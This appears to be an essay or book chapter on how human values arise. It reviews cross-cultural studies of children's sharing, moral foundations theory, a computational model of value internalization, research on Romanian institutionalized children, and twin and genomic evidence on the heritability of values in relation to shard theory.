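Studies of older children reveal more about the content of values, because by that age children differ between societies. Bailey House and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, studied sharing in eight societies, ranging from city dwellers to foragers. Participants decided whether to give up a reward so that someone else would get one. Among adults, what others in their society considered the right choice best predicted how much people shared.

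Young children's sharing had little to do with local standards, but it came to resemble that of local adults in middle childhood, from roughly six to eight onwards. House and colleagues also told some children that a particular choice was right, to see whether they would follow a norm they had just heard. Children became more responsive to such messages at about the same ages in every society, which was also when sharing began to diverge between societies. The researchers concluded that people everywhere develop the same psychology for following norms and then apply it to different norms.

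Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) had earlier found something similar for fairness. They let children in seven societies accept or refuse a division of sweets between themselves and another child. If they refused, neither child got any. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies refused some divisions that gave them less than the other child. Older children also tended to refuse divisions that gave them more, but only in Canada, the United States and Uganda. Refusing a smaller share might therefore owe a good deal to inheritance, or to experiences that all children have, while refusing a larger share seems to depend much more on where a child grows up.

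### Moral foundations as a first draft

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph explain this mixture by comparing inherited morality to the first draft of a book, which experience then revises. They borrowed the comparison from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who uses "innate" to mean organised before experience rather than impossible to change. Their theory proposes several moral foundations, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each makes people quick to react to certain situations and to learn certain virtues. For example, a child might inherit a readiness to feel disgust at contamination, and a religious community might extend that feeling to forbidden foods. In a community that rarely talks about purity, that readiness would remain undeveloped.

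Some moral ideas recur widely. Oliver Curry and colleagues (2019) searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperation, including helping relatives, returning favours, bravery and respect for other people's property. They found 962 passages containing a moral judgement of such behaviour, and the judgement was positive in 961 of them. But groups that condemned such behaviour would have trouble surviving, so communities everywhere could have learned to approve of it.

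The specific list of foundations has less support. A study of 27 countries by Burcu Iurino and Gerard Saucier (2020) found that people's answers to the standard questionnaire did not sort well into the five expected groups. Mohammad Atari, Haidt and colleagues later revised the questionnaire and divided fairness into equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute). That improved the measure, but a list that researchers revise to fit questionnaire answers is not strong evidence of separate inherited systems. The philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland had objected in 2011 that the theory had little support from genetics or neuroscience and that its list could easily be longer or shorter.

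People who stress culture have sometimes overreached too, as with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with arrowheads at its ends looks shorter than an equal line whose fins point outwards. Joseph Henrich and colleagues helped to make it a famous example of cultural learning in 2010 by citing old fieldwork in which some peoples, such as San foragers of the Kalahari, hardly saw the illusion. The usual explanation was that people learn it from the corners of buildings. The analogy with values was that if culture could change how long a line looks, it could surely change what seems fair. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone challenged the example in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (2025). They point out that fish and other animals are subject to the illusion, that children blind from birth see it soon after surgery gives them sight, and that it also works with curved figures and by touch. They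 also found the old fieldwork inconsistent and poorly controlled. Their argument undermines the analogy but doesn't affect the evidence on sharing, because House and colleagues measured those differences directly.

Haidt and Joseph's theory would be stronger if it predicted which norms children find hard to learn. Cook and Mineka could show that monkeys are prepared to fear snakes because the same training failed to make them fear flowers. In a comparable experiment, researchers would teach children new norms about harm or sharing and equally simple norms about something morally neutral, then compare how quickly the children learned each kind. If they learned both kinds equally well, inherited foundations would explain little.

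### Is caring about norms itself learned?

Children become attached to rules early. In a 2008 experiment by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, an adult showed two- and three-year-olds how to play a made-up game. When a puppet then played it differently, many of the three-year-olds objected that this wasn't how the game went. The children had nothing to gain by correcting the puppet. Many psychologists think such behaviour comes from an inherited norm psychology, a set of mechanisms specialised for learning, following and enforcing rules.

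Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, disputes this in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. She divides what people do with norms into complying with them, enforcing them and commenting on them. Some of this requires only processes that humans share with many other animals. A child who gets a scowl whenever she grabs food from the table will stop grabbing it, much as a rat stops pressing a lever that gives it a shock. The rest requires thinking explicitly about what people ought to do. Heyes argues that children build this ability from reasoning and an understanding of other minds, and that they learn it through conversation and correction, the way they learn to read.

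The puppet experiment doesn't refute Heyes, because by the age of three a child has heard thousands of instructions about how to do things properly. The finding that children in eight societies became responsive to norms at similar ages doesn't refute her either, because adults in all those societies presumably correct children. The best evidence for her view is indirect. Deaf children whose parents do not sign are often years late in understanding that another person can hold a false belief, while deaf children with fluent signing parents are not. If understanding other minds depends this much on conversation, reasoning about norms may too. But a child could need conversation to exercise an inherited ability, so the delay doesn't settle the question.

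In earlier work, Heyes allows that humans inherit more tolerance of company than other apes do, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and a liking for getting a response from other people. But she rejects inherited drives specialised for norms.

### Sympathy and approval as rewards

Byrnes puts more weight on inherited drives. He hypothesises that a compassion circuit produces both compassion and the wish to be liked, which he calls "Sympathy Reward" and "Approval Reward" in posts from November 2025 that build on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He considers the wish to be liked central to seeking status and following norms. He also suggests a separate drive to be feared, which would lead people to seek dominance rather than prestige.

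On this account, the genome specifies no norms. A girl will feel good about sharing if she grows up among people who admire generosity, or about not crying if they admire toughness. This fits the evidence from House and colleagues well, but it doesn't explain why children don't follow local standards of sharing until middle childhood, when Byrnes says they want admiration much earlier. Younger children may not yet know what earns admiration, or they may want the reward more than the admiration.

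Adult approval can't fully explain how children acquire moral values. In work that Judith Smetana began in 1981, preschool children tended to say that hitting another child would be wrong even at a nursery with no rule against it, but they were much more willing to accept putting toys in the wrong place if there were no rule. Children who had only absorbed what adults approve of should treat the two more alike, since adults forbid both. Sympathy could explain the difference, because hitting makes another child cry and misplacing toys doesn't. Geraci and colleagues cite studies in which newborns became more distressed at another newborn's cry than at their own, which some researchers consider an early form of empathy. An inherited moral foundation of care would explain the difference between hitting and misplacing toys equally well. Learning might too, because adults who stop a fight usually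 talk about the victim's feelings.

### A learner whose caregiver leaves

Approval also stops when the person who gives it leaves. An ordinary learned value estimate should then fall, which predicts that the woman who found the wallet would keep the money. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a computer model to show how a learner might keep a value after approval stops. They adapted a method that AI companies use to train language models, in which a program learns to predict human ratings and then supplies ratings of its own.

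The learner in the model is an arrow on a five-by-five grid, with three obstacles and a green square in random places. It can turn or move forward, and each move forward reduces its reward by 0.045 units. The green square is not rewarding in itself, but a simulated caregiver gives the learner 0.4 units of reward whenever it gets there.

1. While the caregiver is present, the learner practises for 6,000 rounds and gradually learns to reach the green square.
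2. It also stores what it did in each situation and how much approval followed. A second network, the internal reward model, trains on these records until it can predict the caregiver's response to a given action.
3. The caregiver leaves, and the learner gets no more approval.
4. The internal reward model now produces the reward that it predicts the caregiver would have given, and the learner goes on learning from that.

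The total reward at any moment is

total = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ,

where Rₑ is the reward or cost from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's approval, Rᵢ is the predicted approval, and P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent. Take a trip that needs four moves forward, ignore the slight discount for delay, and suppose that the internal model predicts approval of 0.38.

| Situation | Cost of moving | Approval | Total |
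|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver present | −0.18 | 0.40, from the caregiver | 0.22 |
| Caregiver gone, no internal model | −0.18 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Caregiver gone, internal model trained | −0.18 | 0.38, predicted | 0.20 |

A learner without the internal model is worse off making the trip than staying put, so it should stop going. In the simulations, its success rate soon fell to zero. A learner with the internal model reached the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

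The learner also applied the value to new situations. After training with one obstacle, it could teach itself to deal with five, and did about as well as a learner that still received the caregiver's approval. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner explain that recognising a good outcome is easier than planning a route to it, so the internal model can still be right where the old routes fail. In another version, the caregiver gave approval when a second character reached the green square, which it could do only if the learner picked up a boulder to clear the way. The learner kept helping in new grids after the caregiver had gone.

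Too little socialisation had a worse result than forgetting. When the internal model had only a twelfth of the usual data, the learner earned more and more reward from it after the caregiver left but reached the green square less often, because it had found loops of movement that the faulty model scored highly. A child who got praise too rarely or inconsistently might similarly pursue something her parents never meant to encourage.

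Clear approval can also teach the wrong lesson. A parent would more naturally praise the learner for moving the boulder than for what the other character did afterwards, so the learner would come to value moving boulders. Children evidently do better. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner think children work out what the adult was trying to communicate, which their model can't do.

The model shows that a learner can acquire a lasting concern for a goal absent from its original reward function. It doesn't show that children learn this way, and it assumes that approval is rewarding. Byrnes would say that the genome makes approval rewarding, while Heyes could say that it becomes rewarding partly because it comes with food, comfort and play. The model works equally well with either explanation. The caregiver could presumably also have taught the learner to block the other character, which is a problem for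 the model if children acquire some values more easily than others.

Byrnes explains good behaviour in private differently. He thinks the circuit that registers other people also responds when we think about them, so the woman with the wallet might feel a little of the admiration she would get if her friends knew. Researchers could test the two explanations against each other. If she lost all respect for those friends, her pride in returning wallets should fade on Byrnes's account, unless she found other people to admire. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's model, her pride should last, because nothing retrains the internal model once the caregiver has gone.

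### Children from Romanian institutions

All these accounts assume that adults are there to respond to the child. In Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu, tens of thousands of children grew up in institutions where one worker might look after a dozen or more, and few had anyone to become attached to. After the regime fell in 1989, families abroad adopted many of them. Michael Rutter, Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues followed 165 Romanian children, most of them from institutions, who were adopted into British families before the age of about three and a half. They also followed 52 children adopted within Britain.

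Children who left the institutions before six months of age developed much like the British adoptees. Those who stayed longer were more likely to show disinhibited social engagement, which means that they approached strangers without wariness, and some would readily walk off with one without looking back at their parents. They also had more autism-like difficulties and more trouble with attention. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported in 2017 that these problems often lasted into early adulthood, despite many years in stable and mostly well-off homes. Early delays in cognitive ability had largely disappeared by then, and about a fifth of the children who had stayed past six months had no significant problems at any age the researchers checked.

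Families may have chosen healthier children, and children who left institutions early may have differed in other ways. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, led by Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah, addressed this by randomly assigning 136 young children to foster families or the usual institutional care. At age three and a half, about half of the foster children had a secure attachment to their caregiver, compared with fewer than a fifth of those assigned to institutional care. Children who moved to foster care before the age of two generally did better. Foster care helped children form attachments more than it reduced indiscriminate friendliness.

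The children were still interested in people, and many wanted contact with almost anyone, as one would expect if babies inherit a drive for company but need ordinary care to direct it towards particular people, much as imprinting directs a chick. The results count against any theory in which normal social behaviour develops whatever the surroundings, but not against Haidt and Joseph's, in which experience has to revise an innate first draft. Deprivation may also have damaged the children's brains as well as limiting what they could learn, much as closing one eye damages a kitten's sight. Malnutrition alone doesn't explain the problems, because they also occurred in adoptees who had not been underweight.

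Researchers also can't use these follow-ups to decide between Byrnes and Heyes. Children in such institutions went without affection, praise, conversation and patient correction all at once, so the follow-ups don't show which of these they most needed.

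## Twin and genomic studies of differences in values

Children from ordinary homes come to differ in how much they care about power, tradition or other people's welfare. Behaviour geneticists study such differences by comparing relatives who share different amounts of their DNA, and have found that genetic differences are associated with differences in most of the values they have measured. In 2022 Geoffrey Miller argued that these findings contradict shard theory, but whether they do depends on what heritability measures.

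### A ratio of variances

Suppose researchers score everyone in a population on how much they value tradition. The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from the mean, so it is large when people differ a lot. Heritability is the share of this variance that is associated with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance.

Twins provide a way to estimate it. Identical twins have virtually the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. In the simplest model, a² is the heritability and c² is the share of variance due to the shared environment, meaning anything other than genes that makes children from the same family alike. Then

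identical-twin correlation = a² + c²,

fraternal-twin correlation = ½a² + c².

Subtracting the second equation from the first and doubling the result gives

a² = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation).

If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3, the heritability is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4. The shared environment accounts for 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 of the variation. The remaining 0.5 comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, such as different friends, luck and errors in the questionnaire.

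Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait among people is associated with genetic differences between them, so a heritability of 0.4 for attachment to tradition doesn't mean that genes specify 40 per cent of any one person's attachment. Genes build two legs and five fingers on each hand in almost everyone, and most exceptions are due to accidents, so the heritability of both traits is close to zero. Which language a person speaks is wholly learned. Twins who grow up together nearly always speak the same one, whether they are identical or fraternal, so the correlation is close to 1 for both kinds of twins and the heritability is again close to zero. Heritability therefore can't distinguish a trait that genes build in everyone from one that everyone learns.

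Heritability also changes when people's surroundings change. If the genetic variance is 4 and the environmental variance is 6, the heritability is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. If schools and newspapers became more alike and the environmental variance fell to 2, the heritability would rise to 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67, without any change in anyone's genes.

### Twin studies of values

In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined the results of 2,748 papers on 17,804 traits, from blood pressure to social values, and found an average heritability of 0.49. For 69 per cent of the traits, the twin correlations fitted a model in which twins are alike only because of their genes, and the effects of those genes simply add up.

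Many studies of values use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which he found in many countries. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, measured eight of them in 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. The children read descriptions of people, such as someone who likes taking risks and looks for adventures, and rated how similar they were to each person. Many of the parents also took part, so the researchers could separate what parents pass on through genes from what they pass on through upbringing.

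| Value | Identical-twin correlation | Same-sex fraternal-twin correlation | Heritability | Parents' influence through upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Benevolence | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Self-direction | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Conformity | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Stimulation | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Power | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
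| Hedonism | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Security | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The average heritability was 0.26, or 0.37 after correcting for the questionnaire's unreliability. Parents' influence through upbringing accounted for about 0.01 of the variance on average, and other experiences that twins shared, perhaps with friends, accounted for 0.07. Most of the variance came from experiences they didn't share and from measurement error.

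The figures for single values are rough. The correlation for achievement was 0.03 in fraternal twins of the same sex and 0.22 in those of opposite sexes. With only about 130 pairs in each group, chance could easily produce such a gap. For benevolence, the simple formula gives a heritability of 2 × (0.45 − 0.12) = 0.66, which is impossible because heritability can't exceed the identical twins' correlation of 0.45. One explanation is that some genes have an effect only in certain combinations. Identical twins share all of these combinations, but fraternal twins share few. Kandler and colleagues included such effects in their model and estimated heritability at 0.40.

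The tiny estimate for upbringing poses a problem for theories in which parents instil values, such as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's model of a caregiver's approval. If some parents praise ambition and others praise kindness, that difference should make children raised in the same home more alike. But twin studies can't detect the effect of a lesson that nearly all parents teach, because it doesn't make families differ. Parents and children in the German study both gave power the lowest rating and benevolence one of the highest, and Kandler and colleagues suggest that parents may well teach this ranking. Siblings may also react differently to the same parents, which twin models would count as unshared experience.

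*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed every published twin study of values. Most found higher correlations between identical twins than between fraternal twins, and the statistically significant heritabilities ranged from 0.25 to 0.86. That range leaves out estimates too small or uncertain to be significant, like the one for security in the German children. The shared environment generally mattered less than genes.

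Political attitudes show a similar pattern. *Political Attitude and Fertility* reports that twin studies in several cultures have found heritabilities between 0.30 and 0.64. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) summarises earlier research in which genes accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for order, convention and obedience. Environments that twins share accounted for another 10 to 30 per cent, so upbringing may matter more for this attitude than for most of Schwartz's values.

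The evidence on whether Haidt and Joseph's moral foundations are heritable is mixed. Kevin Smith and colleagues reported in 2017 that the foundations showed little sign of heritability and that people's scores changed a good deal over time. In 2023 Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates found substantial heritability in two other samples of twins, using a statistical model that separates broad moral tendencies from measurement error. Even if they are right, this wouldn't show that moral foundations are innate, because a learned taste, such as one for baklava, can also be heritable.

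Twin studies can detect a large effect of shared environment, at least for schooling, so the small effect they find for values isn't built into the method. *Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment*, which pooled 28 groups of twins from 16 countries, put the heritability of education at 0.43 and the effect of shared environment at 0.31.

### Similar treatment and similar parents

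The simple formula assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect the trait. Researchers call this the equal-environments assumption. But identical twins may dress alike, share friends and spend time together more than fraternal twins do. If this makes their values more alike, the formula counts the extra similarity as genetic and doubles it.

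Some of the similar treatment that identical twins receive results from their genes. If their genes make both twins talkative, people will talk to both of them more. Behaviour geneticists usually count this as part of the genetic influence, although it works through the environment. The equal-environments assumption fails when people treat identical twins alike simply because they look alike or because people think of them as a pair.

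*Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites a Minnesota study of identical twins raised in different homes, which estimated the heritability of conservatism at 0.56. Similar treatment in one home therefore can't explain all of the similarity between identical twins. But twins raised apart are rare, some have met before researchers find them, and adoption agencies may place them in similar homes.

Assortative mating, in which similar people have children together, usually makes heritability look too low. People tend to choose partners who share their politics, and a meta-analysis cited by Kandler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values. As a result, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic differences. Identical twins already share all of them, so the gap between the two kinds of twins shrinks, and the formula counts some of the genetic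 similarity as an effect of the home.

Both biases can be large. The same two correlations, 0.5 and 0.3, give quite different answers under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Heritability | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| The simple model is right | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fraternal twins share 60 per cent of the relevant genetic differences | 0.5 | 0 |
| Similar treatment adds 0.1 to the identical-twin correlation | 0.2 | 0.2, plus the 0.1 from similar treatment |

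Studies that include the twins' parents, as both of Kandler's do, can correct for assortative mating because they measure how alike the parents are, but they can't correct for unequal treatment in the same way. Data on other relatives don't necessarily solve the problem either. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* points out that if children pick up an attitude from their parents about as strongly as they inherit traits through genes, culture and genes produce the same pattern of family resemblance. Telling them apart then takes data on separated families, such as those of adopted children.

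### Why DNA-based estimates are lower

Researchers can also estimate heritability directly from DNA. In a genome-wide association study, they test hundreds of thousands or millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs to see which variants are associated with a trait. They use related methods to test whether unrelated people with slightly more similar DNA are also slightly more alike in the trait. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a blog post by a geneticist, puts the usual result for common variants at 20 to 30 per cent of the variance, compared with 50 to 60 per cent in twin studies. Geneticists call this gap missing heritability.

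*Heritability Estimation Approaches Utilizing Genome‐Wide Data* lists several possible reasons why genomic estimates of heritability are lower than family-based ones. Genomic tests may miss rare variants and variants with effects too small to detect. Some effects may depend on combinations of genes or on the environment. Family studies may also count the effects of shared surroundings as genetic.

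DNA-based estimates can also be too high. Dutch-speaking and French-speaking Belgians have slightly different ancestry, so a study that didn't account for ancestry could find hundreds of variants that correlate with which language a Belgian speaks, even though none of them affects language. The same error can occur on a smaller scale whenever ancestry, region and upbringing are correlated, as they often are in studies of attitudes.

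Comparing siblings avoids this problem. Each child gets a random half of each parent's DNA, so some pairs of siblings share 45 per cent of the DNA that varies between people and others share 55 per cent. Because chance determines how much they share, genes are the likely reason if the pairs who share more are also more alike. Another method uses the DNA of parents and children to isolate the effect of this random inheritance. According to *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, both methods give an average heritability of about 30 per cent across the traits studied so far.

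Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, looked for the missing heritability in rare variants. They analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 unrelated people in Britain, including variants that only about one in 10,000 copies of the genome carries. Across 34 traits, the average heritability was 0.28, ranging from 0.08 for number of children to 0.71 for height. Common variants contributed most of it. The total was about 88 per cent of the heritability they estimated by comparing relatives in the same database.

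*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports that both sides of the argument thought this study had settled it, but disagreed about how. Both reactions are understandable. The study recovered 88 per cent of the heritability suggested by comparing relatives, but that comparison gave an average of only about 0.33, well below the usual twin estimates. The result therefore doesn't vindicate the higher figures.

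According to the blog post, twin studies overestimate heritability roughly twofold because they don't fully separate genes from environment. That may be right on average, but the comparison uses different traits and populations. Body mass index doesn't fit the pattern well. The sibling method put its heritability at 39 to 55 per cent, compared with 29 to 34 per cent for two other DNA-based methods. According to the post, this suggests that interactions, which twin studies also pick up, matter for weight.

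The main problem is that these methods have hardly been applied to values. None of the 34 traits in the study by Wainschtein and colleagues is a value or a political attitude. The closest include education, smoking and neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low. Education shows how badly wrong the estimates can be for behaviour. The estimated heritability of education and of scores on a reasoning test was 48 to 61 per cent before the researchers allowed for ancestry and place of birth, and 32 to 34 per cent afterwards. The same corrections made almost no difference to height. A sibling study with about 80,000 pairs estimated the heritability of education at 7.6 per cent, but the true figure could be anything from zero to about 26 per cent.

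In 2019 Andrea Ganna and colleagues studied nearly half a million people and found five places in the genome associated with ever having had a same-sex partner. Together, all the variants they tested accounted for 8 to 25 per cent of the variance in this behaviour. Genetic differences therefore seem to influence whom people have sex with, but no single gene determines it. Because the study surveyed behaviour, it doesn't show how the variants affect attraction.

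In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) scored each person by adding up many genetic variants associated with neuroticism. The scores were associated with people's values in a pattern that followed Schwartz's arrangement of values, in which compatible values sit side by side and conflicting ones opposite. This fits the idea that genes affect values partly by making some people more anxious than others.

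If twin studies overestimate the heritability of values twofold, the corrected average of 0.37 for the German children would fall to just under 0.2. Any theory of values would still have to explain that genetic influence.

### Miller's case against shard theory

Miller also used twin studies to argue against shard theory, which he took to claim that everyone inherits the same few crude rewards and learns the rest. If that were true, people's values should differ because their families, cultures and media differ. Identical twins shouldn't have much more similar values than fraternal twins, and children who grow up together should have similar values whether or not they are related. Twin studies contradict both predictions.

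He added that the finding applies even to abstract political, religious and moral values. It also applies to personality traits, which have heritabilities of around 40 per cent. Miller thinks each of these traits reflects how rewarding someone finds a kind of experience. Extraverts, for instance, find company more rewarding than other people do, and people high in openness find novelty more rewarding. Miller gives the same interpretation to a 2019 meta-analysis of 476 estimates from many animal species, which found an average heritability of 0.24 for behaviours such as exploring, fighting and caring for young.

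His most distinctive argument is that heritability often rises with age. He reasoned that if genes set up a reward system before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as the effects of experience accumulated. According to a review he cites, the heritability of intelligence is about 20 per cent in infancy and about 80 per cent in adulthood. One study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour increased between the ages of two and seven. The change is especially sharp for conservatism. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* summarises research in which identical and fraternal twins were about equally alike until the age of 20, and a genetic influence appeared only after that.

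Miller didn't think his criticisms were necessarily fatal to shard theory. He could imagine a revision that took them into account, but he had no idea what it would look like and very low confidence about whether the theory could be made consistent with the evidence. Several readers objected that heritability couldn't support the conclusions he drew from it. When he asked one of them for a better measure of genetic influence, the reader had none to offer and said he also thought human values were largely genetic.

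### How learned values could be heritable

Pope was surprised that Miller interpreted shard theory as a blank-slate theory. His rough guess was that genes explain about half the variance in a typical trait, including values. He said the theory is about how genes can influence values, given that genes can't easily locate learned concepts in the brain. The theory doesn't predict a particular heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

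Turner had already answered a similar objection with the example of mathematics. Mathematical skill is heritable, but our ancestors had no use for algebra, so genes are unlikely to specify a circuit for it. He suggested that genes might instead affect how well learning works in the parts of the brain that people end up using for mathematics, or how neurons there first connect. He expected the same kind of explanation to work for biases, such as a tendency to avoid risks.

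Genetic differences in learning machinery could make people differ in almost anything they learn, but this reply explains differences in skill better than differences in values. A faster learner will probably get better at algebra, but it isn't obvious why she should care more about tradition or less about power. To explain differences in values, shard theorists also need genetic differences in what people find rewarding.

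Byrnes imagines a girl called Alice, whose inherited reward function would make her sympathetic to authoritarian ideas, but whose sheltered childhood never exposes her to any, so she isn't an authoritarian as a child. By adulthood she has met more people, read more and lived in different places, so she has probably come across such ideas and found that they appeal to her. People with similar reward functions gradually find similar ways of living and thinking, which makes heritability rise with age.

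A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose someone's attitude is the average of her reactions to n encounters with an idea, and each reaction is the sum of an inherited tendency and an element of chance. Averaging leaves the inherited tendency unchanged but shrinks the variance due to chance n times, so

heritability = genetic variance ÷ (genetic variance + chance variance ÷ n).

If the genetic variance is 1 and the chance variance is 4 for a single encounter, averaging over more encounters raises heritability from 0.2 after one to 0.5 after four and 0.8 after 16. Every attitude in this example is learned, and genes have no new effects after birth. Miller's inference that heritability should fall is mistaken because experience can make inherited differences more apparent as well as less. The calculation assumes that encounters happen by chance, and the effect would be even stronger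 in people who choose their own company and reading.

But there is little evidence that this happens with authoritarianism, the attitude in Byrnes's example. Kandler and colleagues studied it in 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They predicted, for much the same reason as Byrnes, that genes would explain more of the variance in the older groups, but they found no significant increase. The effect of environments that only the twins shared did increase, and mattered for the adults but not for the 15-year-olds. The test wasn't very sensitive, because the questionnaire had only four items on authoritarianism and each age group consisted of different people. An earlier study of left–right political orientation did find a larger genetic influence in young adults than in adolescents. So the rise with age looks real for some traits, but it isn't a general law that theories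 must explain.

Byrnes also admits that he doesn't know what reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing. It might involve how unpleasant someone finds disorder, or how much they enjoy other people's deference. His account shows that a learned political attitude could be heritable, but it can't explain how authoritarian attitudes are heritable until someone specifies that reward function.

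### What is left of the objection

Miller's data rule out a theory in which everyone inherits the same rewards and learning machinery, and only upbringing makes people's values differ. Pope and Turner didn't hold that theory, though they had written very little about why people differ. Miller's reading of them was understandable, because they contrasted human values with "an incredibly complicated, genetically hard-coded set of drives". His own description of personality supports their view. If extraverts are people who find company especially rewarding, then genes affect their values through the reward function, where shard theory expects genes to act.

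Pope's reply makes the theory compatible with almost any heritability, so the twin studies don't support it either. The same is true of Byrnes's theory and of evolved modules. A heritability of 0.4 for how much people value fairness could come from genetic variation in a module for fairness, in how much people enjoy being liked, or in how fast they learn.

Miller also complained, separately from his complaint about heritability, that shard theorists ask what genes can build but seldom ask what a value evolved to do, such as protect children or keep a mate. The replies about mechanism don't address this. Twin studies don't support his criticism, though, because they measure differences between people, and selection may have left few differences in the genes that matter most for survival.

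Researchers could learn more from twin studies about how genes influence values if they measured people's reactions as well as their opinions. For example, they could record how strongly young twins react to disorder and ask about their politics 20 years later. If genes affect authoritarianism mainly by making disorder unpleasant, controlling for the childhood reactions should remove most of the extra similarity between identical twins' political views.
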